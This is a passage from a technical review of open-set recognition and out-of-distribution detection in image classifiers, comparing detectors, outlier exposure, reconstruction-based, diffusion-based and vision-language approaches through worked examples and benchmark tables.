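The same problem arises with a single feature. Suppose its mean is 0 for known images and 2 for an unseen class, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A detector that treats high values as new has an AUROC of 0.921, but this falls to 0.079 if the unseen class has a mean of −2 instead. A detector that uses the distance from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of 0.855 in both cases. It is safer, but less accurate than a detector that uses the correct direction.

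### How both findings can be true

Vaze and colleagues report averages over many unseen classes, while Li and colleagues show that particular unseen classes are almost never rejected. Both results can hold if networks learn only the features they need to tell their known classes apart. A new bird species will usually have an unusual combination of the features that separate a hundred known species, so average rejection improves as the known task becomes harder and the network becomes better at it. But a new species that matches a known one on all of those features will still be accepted.

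On this view, an unseen class that looks nothing like the known ones could also be accepted if it activates the features that separate them. The striped textures are one example. Vaze and colleagues found another when they trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used the maximum logit to detect other images. Random noise was harder to detect than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.735 compared with 0.777, although no person would confuse noise with a photograph. The Semantic Shift Benchmark shows that resemblance as people see it is a useful guide to how hard an unseen class is to detect, but these examples show that the guide is incomplete.

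After a network accepts an unseen class, one can always suggest that the class has the features that the network uses to tell the known classes apart. This reasoning risks being circular, so a fair test has to predict beforehand which unseen classes the network will accept.

### A test case: which generator made the image?

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) comes close to such a test. It describes a small network trained to identify which image generator produced a picture. The classes are the generators, and many of them are related, because developers often make a new generator by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training a copy of it further. If an unseen variant keeps the traces that identify its parent, a network trained on the parent or another variant should accept the unseen variant's pictures.

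Livne and colleagues trained a network on pictures from 17 of 27 generators and kept the other 10 as unseen classes, repeating this with five random divisions. The network classifies patches of 64 by 64 pixels and averages their logits. It identified the known generators with 95.8% accuracy, and its maximum softmax score separated known from unseen generators with an average AUROC of 0.896, which is good compared with results on the other benchmarks.

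That average hides very large differences. The table shows how often the network rejected pictures from particular unseen generators, at a threshold that accepted 95% of pictures from known ones:

| Unseen generator | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| DreamShaper, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 88% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 84% |
| Seven other members of the Flux family | 46–55% |
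| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 41% |
| Four fine-tuned variants of SDXL | 8–37% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The SDXL variants fit the prediction well, as does Stable Diffusion 3.5, which its developers built from scratch with new components. Midjourney 6 also fits, since the network accepted it when Midjourney 7 was among the known generators. But the network usually rejected DreamShaper, a fine-tuned variant, and it accepted DALL·E 3 and Grok 2, although neither has a listed relative among the 27. Shared ancestry therefore only partly predicts which generators the network accepts. Many of these figures come from only one or two of the five divisions.

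The network rejected 3% of pictures from Midjourney version 6 when version 7 was known, but 69% of pictures from version 7 when version 6 was known. Resemblance between the two versions cannot explain this difference alone, because it is the same in both directions. Version 7 may have traces that version 6 lacks, or the other known generators in each division may have required the network to use different features. Livne and colleagues did not test either explanation.

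They did test what the network responds to, using a version trained on 25 generators. They added the fine texture from one generator's pictures to a real photograph, another generator's picture or a flat grey field. As they made the texture stronger, the network increasingly attributed all three to the generator that supplied it. A grey field with the right texture is much like the fur rug in the earlier example, since it has the separating feature and almost nothing else. For this task, though, fine texture is a legitimate clue, because the generator does leave it in its pictures.

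Livne and colleagues also froze the features of the network trained on 17 generators and fitted a new last layer to all 27. It identified pictures from the 10 new generators with 85.1% accuracy, while accuracy on the original 17 fell only from 95.8% to 93.3%. The features learned from 17 generators were therefore enough to identify most pictures from the other 10. As with the transformers that Li and colleagues studied, much of the failure to reject unseen classes came from the score rather than from missing features. But fitting the new layer required labelled pictures from the unseen generators, which a detector would not have.

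### What defenders of these detectors can reply

The experiment with dogs may be unfair because three classes may be too few to define what counts as new. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle is new if the classes are breeds, but it belongs to a known class if they are dogs and cats. The training images do not show which is meant, whereas a hundred bird species make it fairly clear that each species is a class. This ambiguity is a good reason not to generalise from very small class lists, but it does not explain the failures on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

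Detectors that need no extra training can reach an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9 on benchmarks. This is far better than guessing and may be enough to send suspicious images to a person for review, but the error rate at a given threshold can still be high. *TriScore* (2026) reports results for many detectors on four standard open-set splits. A detector based on the nearest training images had one of the best average AUROCs, 0.848, yet at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 49% of unseen ones on average. The maximum logit accepted 9% of unseen handwritten digits but 75% of images from unseen CIFAR-10 classes.

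A stronger reply is that no detector works for every kind of unseen class, so classifiers shouldn't be blamed for falling short of an oracle. The best possible score for a given unseen class is the ratio p(x|known) / p(x|unseen), and the second density is not available before the class appears. In the single-feature example, the best detector for one unseen class was the worst for its mirror image. Li and colleagues accept that generative models face this difficulty too. Their narrower complaint is that classifiers can miss even differences that are obvious to people.

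The criticism also applies less to detectors that use more than the logits and the second-to-last layer. GRAM, one of the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, compares statistics of the activity in many layers with those of the training images. Its AUROC was 0.897 whether the known images were classified correctly or not, and its scores did not separate those two groups at all. Uncertainty about the label therefore does not raise GRAM's novelty score. The oracle's limit does not apply to GRAM either, because earlier layers can hold information that is missing from the last features. GRAM had the second-best average rank across the 56 networks. SCALE, which adjusts the last features before scoring them, ranked best, but its results depended much more than GRAM's on how the network had been trained.

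## Training classifiers to keep more than the separating features

A better score can only recover information that the network has kept. COSTARR, for example, recovers features that the last-layer weights suppress. Other researchers have changed the training so that the network keeps more. The smallest changes still use only labelled images of known classes. Larger changes add example outliers, train the network to reconstruct its input, or replace the discriminative classifier with a generative one.

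### Combining networks that learned different features

Xu and colleagues concluded from their experiments with coloured shapes and CIFAR-100 that networks with more varied features detect unseen classes better. To get more variety, they combine networks trained by supervised contrastive learning. This method rewards a network for giving similar features to images of the same class and dissimilar features to images of different classes. For an image i and another image p of the same class, the loss is:

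−log [e^(s_ip / τ) / Σ_a e^(s_ia / τ)]

Here s is the similarity between two images' features, measured by the angle between them, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much weight each pair gets in training. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.8 to one of a dog and 0.4 to one of a truck. At a temperature of 0.5, training pushes the dog's features away from the cat's 2.2 times as hard as it pushes the truck's. At 0.05, it pushes them about 3,000 times as hard, so training concentrates on the pairs that are easiest to confuse.

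Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at six temperatures between 0.005 and 1. They used each network's feature norm as its detection score and added up the scores of the networks they combined. The mean AUROCs over different choices of temperature were:

| Networks combined | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.893 | 0.744 |
| Two | 0.910 | 0.788 |
| Three | 0.924 | 0.796 |

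One bad network accounts for about half of the gain on TinyImageNet. At a temperature of 1, a single network scored only 0.586, while the other five averaged 0.771. Groups of three that left out this temperature averaged 0.796, a gain of about 0.025 over those five. The best pair (0.814) scored slightly higher than the best group of three (0.810).

Combining networks often helps even if their training differs only in the random starting weights. Xu and colleagues compared networks trained at the same temperature with networks trained at different ones, but they did not compare AUROC. Networks trained at different temperatures agreed less often about unseen images, and their joined features classified known images more accurately. This is good evidence that temperature changes what a network learns, but it does not show how much of the AUROC gain comes from temperature. A single plain classifier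 that Vaze and colleagues trained carefully reached an AUROC of 0.830 on TinyImageNet, although differences in the networks and class splits make the comparison inexact.

Like cross-entropy, the contrastive loss does not constrain the features that known classes share, because adding the same amount to all of an image's similarities leaves the loss unchanged. Combining networks trained this way can capture more of the features that separate the known classes, but the loss does not require any of the networks to learn what those classes have in common.

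Researchers also treat disagreement between the networks in an ensemble as a sign of an unseen class. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network best fits the training data, so it shrinks as the training set grows, even though unseen classes remain just as new. They tested this argument with a last layer that represents a range of possible weights, trained to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. With more training data, it got worse at detecting unseen classes, and its performance approached that of a layer with fixed weights. The objection does not apply directly to Xu and colleagues' method, which adds up feature norms and does not use disagreement.

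### Showing the network what to reject

Example outliers can turn a shared feature into a separating one. If all the known classes are animals and the outliers are buildings, the network has a reason to learn what animals have in common. In outlier exposure, training adds a second term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy on known images + α × cross-entropy on outliers

The target for an outlier is a probability of 1/K for each of the K known classes, so the network learns to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. The weight α sets how much the outliers count in training. Another version adds an "unknown" class and trains the network to assign outliers to it.

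Both versions depend on which outliers the engineer chooses. In the Gaussian example, the shared measurement x₂ is close to 3 for both known classes. Suppose the chosen outliers have the same x₁ values as the known images, but x₂ values around −3. The log-odds of "known" against "unknown" are then 6x₂, so a classifier with an "unknown" class will reject new images near −3. An unseen class with x₂ values around 9 is just as far from the known classes, but its log-odds are about 54, compared with 18 for a typical known image. The classifier would therefore give these unseen images a higher probability of being known than it gives typical known images.

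Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The added "unknown" class had the same limit in their test with keyboards and porcupines.

Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on the known classes. The drop was over 10% when the test pictures came from other collections or had noise, blur or similar damage. A network trained to give low confidence to a wide range of unfamiliar pictures may also give low confidence to a blurred cat, which an open-set system should still label correctly.

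### Making the network redraw its input

A network that has to reproduce an image can't discard everything its classes share. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi et al., 2019) applies this idea in a classifier called CROSR, which outputs the usual logits y and a compact code z. The code combines a short list of numbers from each of several layers, so it can include details that later layers lose. During training, a second network reconstructs the image from z, and the loss adds the reconstruction error to the classification error.

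At test time CROSR no longer redraws anything. It joins y and z into one list and measures how far this list lies from the average for each known class:

d(x, class k) = ‖[y, z] − μ_k‖

OpenMax then turns the distances into a probability of "unknown", as it does with logits alone. Yoshihashi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with photographs from two other collections as outliers. The next table shows F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections, averaged over the ten classes and "unknown". The ranges show how the scores varied across four sets of outliers.

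| Training and score | Plain network | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only, OpenMax on logits | 0.657–0.684 | 0.688–0.726 |
| With redrawing, OpenMax on logits | 0.655–0.675 | 0.712–0.760 |
| With redrawing, CROSR on logits and code | 0.720–0.749 | 0.714–0.763 |

In the plain network, training with redrawing made a difference only when the score also used the code. The network had kept extra information, but its logits did not reflect it. Yoshihashi and colleagues draw this conclusion for natural images in general, but their results for a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, were different. Redrawing improved the DenseNet's logits themselves, and using the code as well added almost nothing.

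On TinyImageNet, CROSR's AUROC was 0.589, compared with 0.576 for OpenMax and 0.580 and 0.586 for two methods that train on artificially generated outliers. All four are far below what later researchers achieved by training a plain classifier for longer. On handwritten digits, CROSR raised the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.793 when the outliers were letters from other alphabets, but lowered it from 0.890 to 0.826 when they were pure noise. Replacing the simple distance with a learned boundary around the known images gave 0.979 for noise and 0.702 for letters. Neither method was best for both kinds of outlier, but the higher noise score shows that the code held information about the noise that the distance did not use.

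### Scoring what the features leave unexplained

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a standard detector notices the owl's missing fur but not its beak. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure the beak as well. They used B-cos networks, whose units respond strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights. For any one image, such a network's whole computation reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Training also pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the image that produced the output. If θ(x) is the list of weights for image x, the novelty score is:

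novelty = 1 − cos(θ(x), x)

Suppose an image has four equally strong parts and the weights line up with three of them. The cosine is 3 / (2 × √3), or 0.87, and the novelty is 0.13. If the weights lined up with all four, the novelty would be zero. Sivaprasad and Fritz add the novelty to a familiarity score, which is the distance from the image's features to those of the two nearest training images.

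The task was anomaly detection, in which one class counts as normal and everything else as abnormal. Across eight datasets, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. On three of the datasets, adding the novelty score cut missed anomalies by about 40%, at thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test anomalies. A harder test paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class most easily confused with it. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves, but stayed at 0.83 for trucks against pickup trucks.

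The results show that unexplained content can reveal anomalies that familiar features miss. However, the method requires knowing something about the anomaly in advance, because Sivaprasad and Fritz measured novelty at a different layer for scratches and other small defects than for new kinds of object. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet, so it already had features for many of the "new" objects. The test used only one normal class, so it does not show how the score would work in a network that also has to separate many known classes.

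### Classifying with a model of the images

Generative classifiers require the biggest change from ordinary training, because they have to model how the images of each class look. The usual choice today is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise ε to an image x to produce a noisy version x_t, and the network learns to predict the noise from x_t and the class label y. To predict the noise well, the network has to model the whole image, including the legs and eyes that cats share with dogs.

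The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes how such a model can classify a picture:

- Add several samples of random noise to the picture, at several strengths.
- For each candidate class, give the model the noisy pictures together with that class's label, and have it predict the noise.
- Average the prediction errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

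This works because the error approximates the density that Bayes' rule needs. Leaving aside a constant and the weight given to each noise level:

log p(x|y) ≈ −average of ‖predicted noise(x_t, y) − ε‖²

The method is slow because the model must run many times for every class. With 1,000 classes and 100 noisy versions of each picture, labelling one picture takes 100,000 runs. Li, Kumar and Pathak say the method currently takes too much computation to be practical.

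They compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones on five datasets where an unreliable clue predicts the label in training. In Waterbirds, for example, water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The hard test is accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land. In CelebA, which asks whether a person's hair is blond, the difficult group is blond men. Camelyon uses tissue slides from a new hospital, and FMoW uses satellite images from a later period and the worst region. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its generative classifier predicts the comment word by word instead of removing noise. The accuracies, in percent, were:

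| Dataset | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, generative | Hard test, ordinary | Hard test, best of three remedies | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

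The three remedies are existing ways to make a discriminative classifier rely less on such clues. The generative classifier did best on every hard test, but its lead ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, it beat the best remedy by 3.3 points on the hard test but scored almost 11 points below the ordinary classifier on the usual test.

The diffusion model had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million in a ResNet-50, so size could have explained the advantage. But larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. A second check on CivilComments used the same network design for three different training objectives:

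| What the network learned to predict | Usual test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

It helped to make the decision depend on how well each class accounts for the whole input. Learning to predict the text did not help as long as the network still chose the label discriminatively. Similarly, CROSR's plain network kept extra information that its logits did not use.

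Li, Kumar and Pathak also show that generative classifiers are not always better. They compared a simple generative method with a discriminative one on artificial data with one reliable feature, one unreliable feature and many noisy ones. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, the generative method almost ignored the unreliable feature, even with only 16 training examples. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both the usual test and the hard test.

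None of these tests includes an unseen class, so they don't show whether generative classifiers can reject one. They show that these classifiers label unusual members of known classes, such as a water bird on land, more reliably. The classifiers also use Bayes' rule to compare only the known classes. Suppose the average error for a photograph of a cat is 0.20 with the label "cat" and 0.26 with "truck", while a fur rug has errors of 0.50 and 0.56. The differences are the same, so the classifier gives both pictures the same probability of "cat". To reject the rug, a system has to use the size of the errors, which indicates how probable the picture is under the model.

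### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Density models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than the images they were trained on, so looking for low densities can miss unseen classes. One reason is that the image with the highest density may be nothing like a typical one. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent, each following a bell curve with the same average and a variance of 1. A uniform image with every value at that average would have the highest density, about e^1536 times that of a typical image. But practically no real image would look like that, because there are far more ways for the values to vary than to all be equal.

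One could instead test whether a picture is typical, but Li and colleagues point out that the answer depends on which property one measures. The uniform picture's values have a normal average but vary by a highly abnormal amount. Density has a similar weakness, because it changes when the same pictures are encoded differently.

A more accurate model of the features doesn't necessarily detect unseen classes better either. In the earlier single-feature example, known values centre on 0 and those of the unseen class on 2, so the correct density peaks at 0. Li and colleagues show that a badly wrong model whose peak lies far below 0 detects the unseen class better, because it assigns low density to every high value. They also found that as they made a Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's features less accurate, its detection of unseen ImageNet classes steadily improved.

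They also tested a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Its denoising error detected plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures, because the model accurately removed noise even from textures it had never been trained on.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain how this can happen. For a model that is perfectly trained on known images, they prove that the difference in average error has two parts:

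error on unseen images − error on known images = difference in difficulty + mismatch

An image set's difficulty is the error that even a perfect model of that set would make, because noise destroys some information. The mismatch is the extra error from using a model of the wrong images, and it is never negative. Suppose the difficulty is 0.30 for known photographs and 0.10 for smooth, simple unseen pictures, and the mismatch adds 0.12 for the unseen pictures. Their average error is then 0.22, which is lower than the error for the known photographs.

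In their second example, the known images lie on two parallel sheets, and the unseen ones lie halfway between them. With heavy noise, a picture could have come from either sheet, so the model predicts a point near the middle, which is wrong for known images but nearly right for unseen ones. The model's uncertainty about the two sheets is still detectable, because small changes to the noisy picture change its prediction a lot.

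DUO therefore combines the denoising error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues tested it on diffusion models trained without labels. Five of their twelve combinations show how much the choice of score matters:

| Training images | Outliers | Likelihood | Denoising error | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
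| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.544 |

Likelihood performed close to chance in most of these cases, but the large gains from DUO show that the models contained useful information about what was new. The low score for faces is surprising, since CIFAR-100 contains few close-up portraits and a person could easily tell the two collections apart. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise reports that combining several statistics from a diffusion model works better than using a single score. On ImageNet, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.653 for the best single-score method tested.

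These studies use diffusion models only as detectors, without requiring them to name the known classes. Direct open-set tests of diffusion classifiers appear rare. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) has one of the designs closest to such a test. It trains a single diffusion model on several classes of authentic printed security patterns, gives the model each pattern's source printer, and flags a pattern as suspicious if the model reconstructs it badly. But its classes are printers, so it does not show how a diffusion classifier would treat an unseen animal or vehicle.

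### Broad training and a supplied list of labels

Instead of changing the objective, an engineer can start from a network that has already learned from a vast and varied collection of images. Such a network needs features for far more than the known classes. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without any labels. Li and colleagues compared versions of both, adapted to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The table shows how many outliers each accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, with the maximum logit as the score:

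| Network | Unseen ImageNet classes | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 54% |
| CLIP, large version | 69% | 44% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 45% | 34% |

Broad training probably explains much of this improvement, but the two pretrained networks are also much larger than the ResNet-50. Their training images may have included many of the "unseen" classes, as with the vision transformer that did not fit Vaze and colleagues' trend. This still helps users, as long as the objects that turn up later are also common on the internet. Even so, the best of these networks accepted almost half of the images from unseen ImageNet classes.

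A vision-language model such as CLIP can also classify images without further training. It converts the image and each label the user supplies into numbers, then picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the image's. Even if it saw thousands of dogs in training, it has to label a picture of a dog "cat" or "truck" if those are the only labels supplied. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines an unseen class for these models as one missing from the user's labels, whether or not it appeared in training.

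They tested six such classifiers twice on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed. In the second test every answer is wrong, so the model should reject the image. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test, only 46 to 58% of the accepted answers across both tests were correct. Without a threshold, 38% of CLIP's answers would have been correct. The second test is hard because removing one breed of dog leaves many similar breeds on the list, but a user who forgets a label could easily create the same situation.

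Miller and colleagues also compared two kinds of score: the raw similarity between the picture and the best label, and softmax, which compares the labels with one another. Softmax did better, with an AUROC of 0.797 for CLIP, against 0.722 for raw similarity. This is despite raw similarity seeming closer to recognition, because it does not depend on the other labels. A match between one picture and one label is therefore not a dependable measure of recognition, even in a model trained on a huge range of objects.

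Two simple remedies had serious drawbacks. The first was to add 2,500 made-up words such as "braxl" to the list of labels, giving the model something else to choose when no real label fits. This reduced the number of images that ImageBind wrongly gave a real label from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. CLIP still gave a real label to 35,092 of the 50,000 images. The second remedy was to add real nouns so that fewer objects would be missing from the list. This worsened both ordinary accuracy and rejection, because each new label is another chance to be wrong.

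More recent work suggests that the internal features of such systems may be more useful for detecting unseen classes than their confidence in their answers. *RSAJEV* (2026) tested a classifier of aerial images that chooses from a list of options given in its prompt. After the classifier was trained on 14 land-use classes, its confidence in its answer separated images of those classes from images of seven unseen classes with an AUROC of 0.76. Scores that compared its internal features with those of known examples separated them better.
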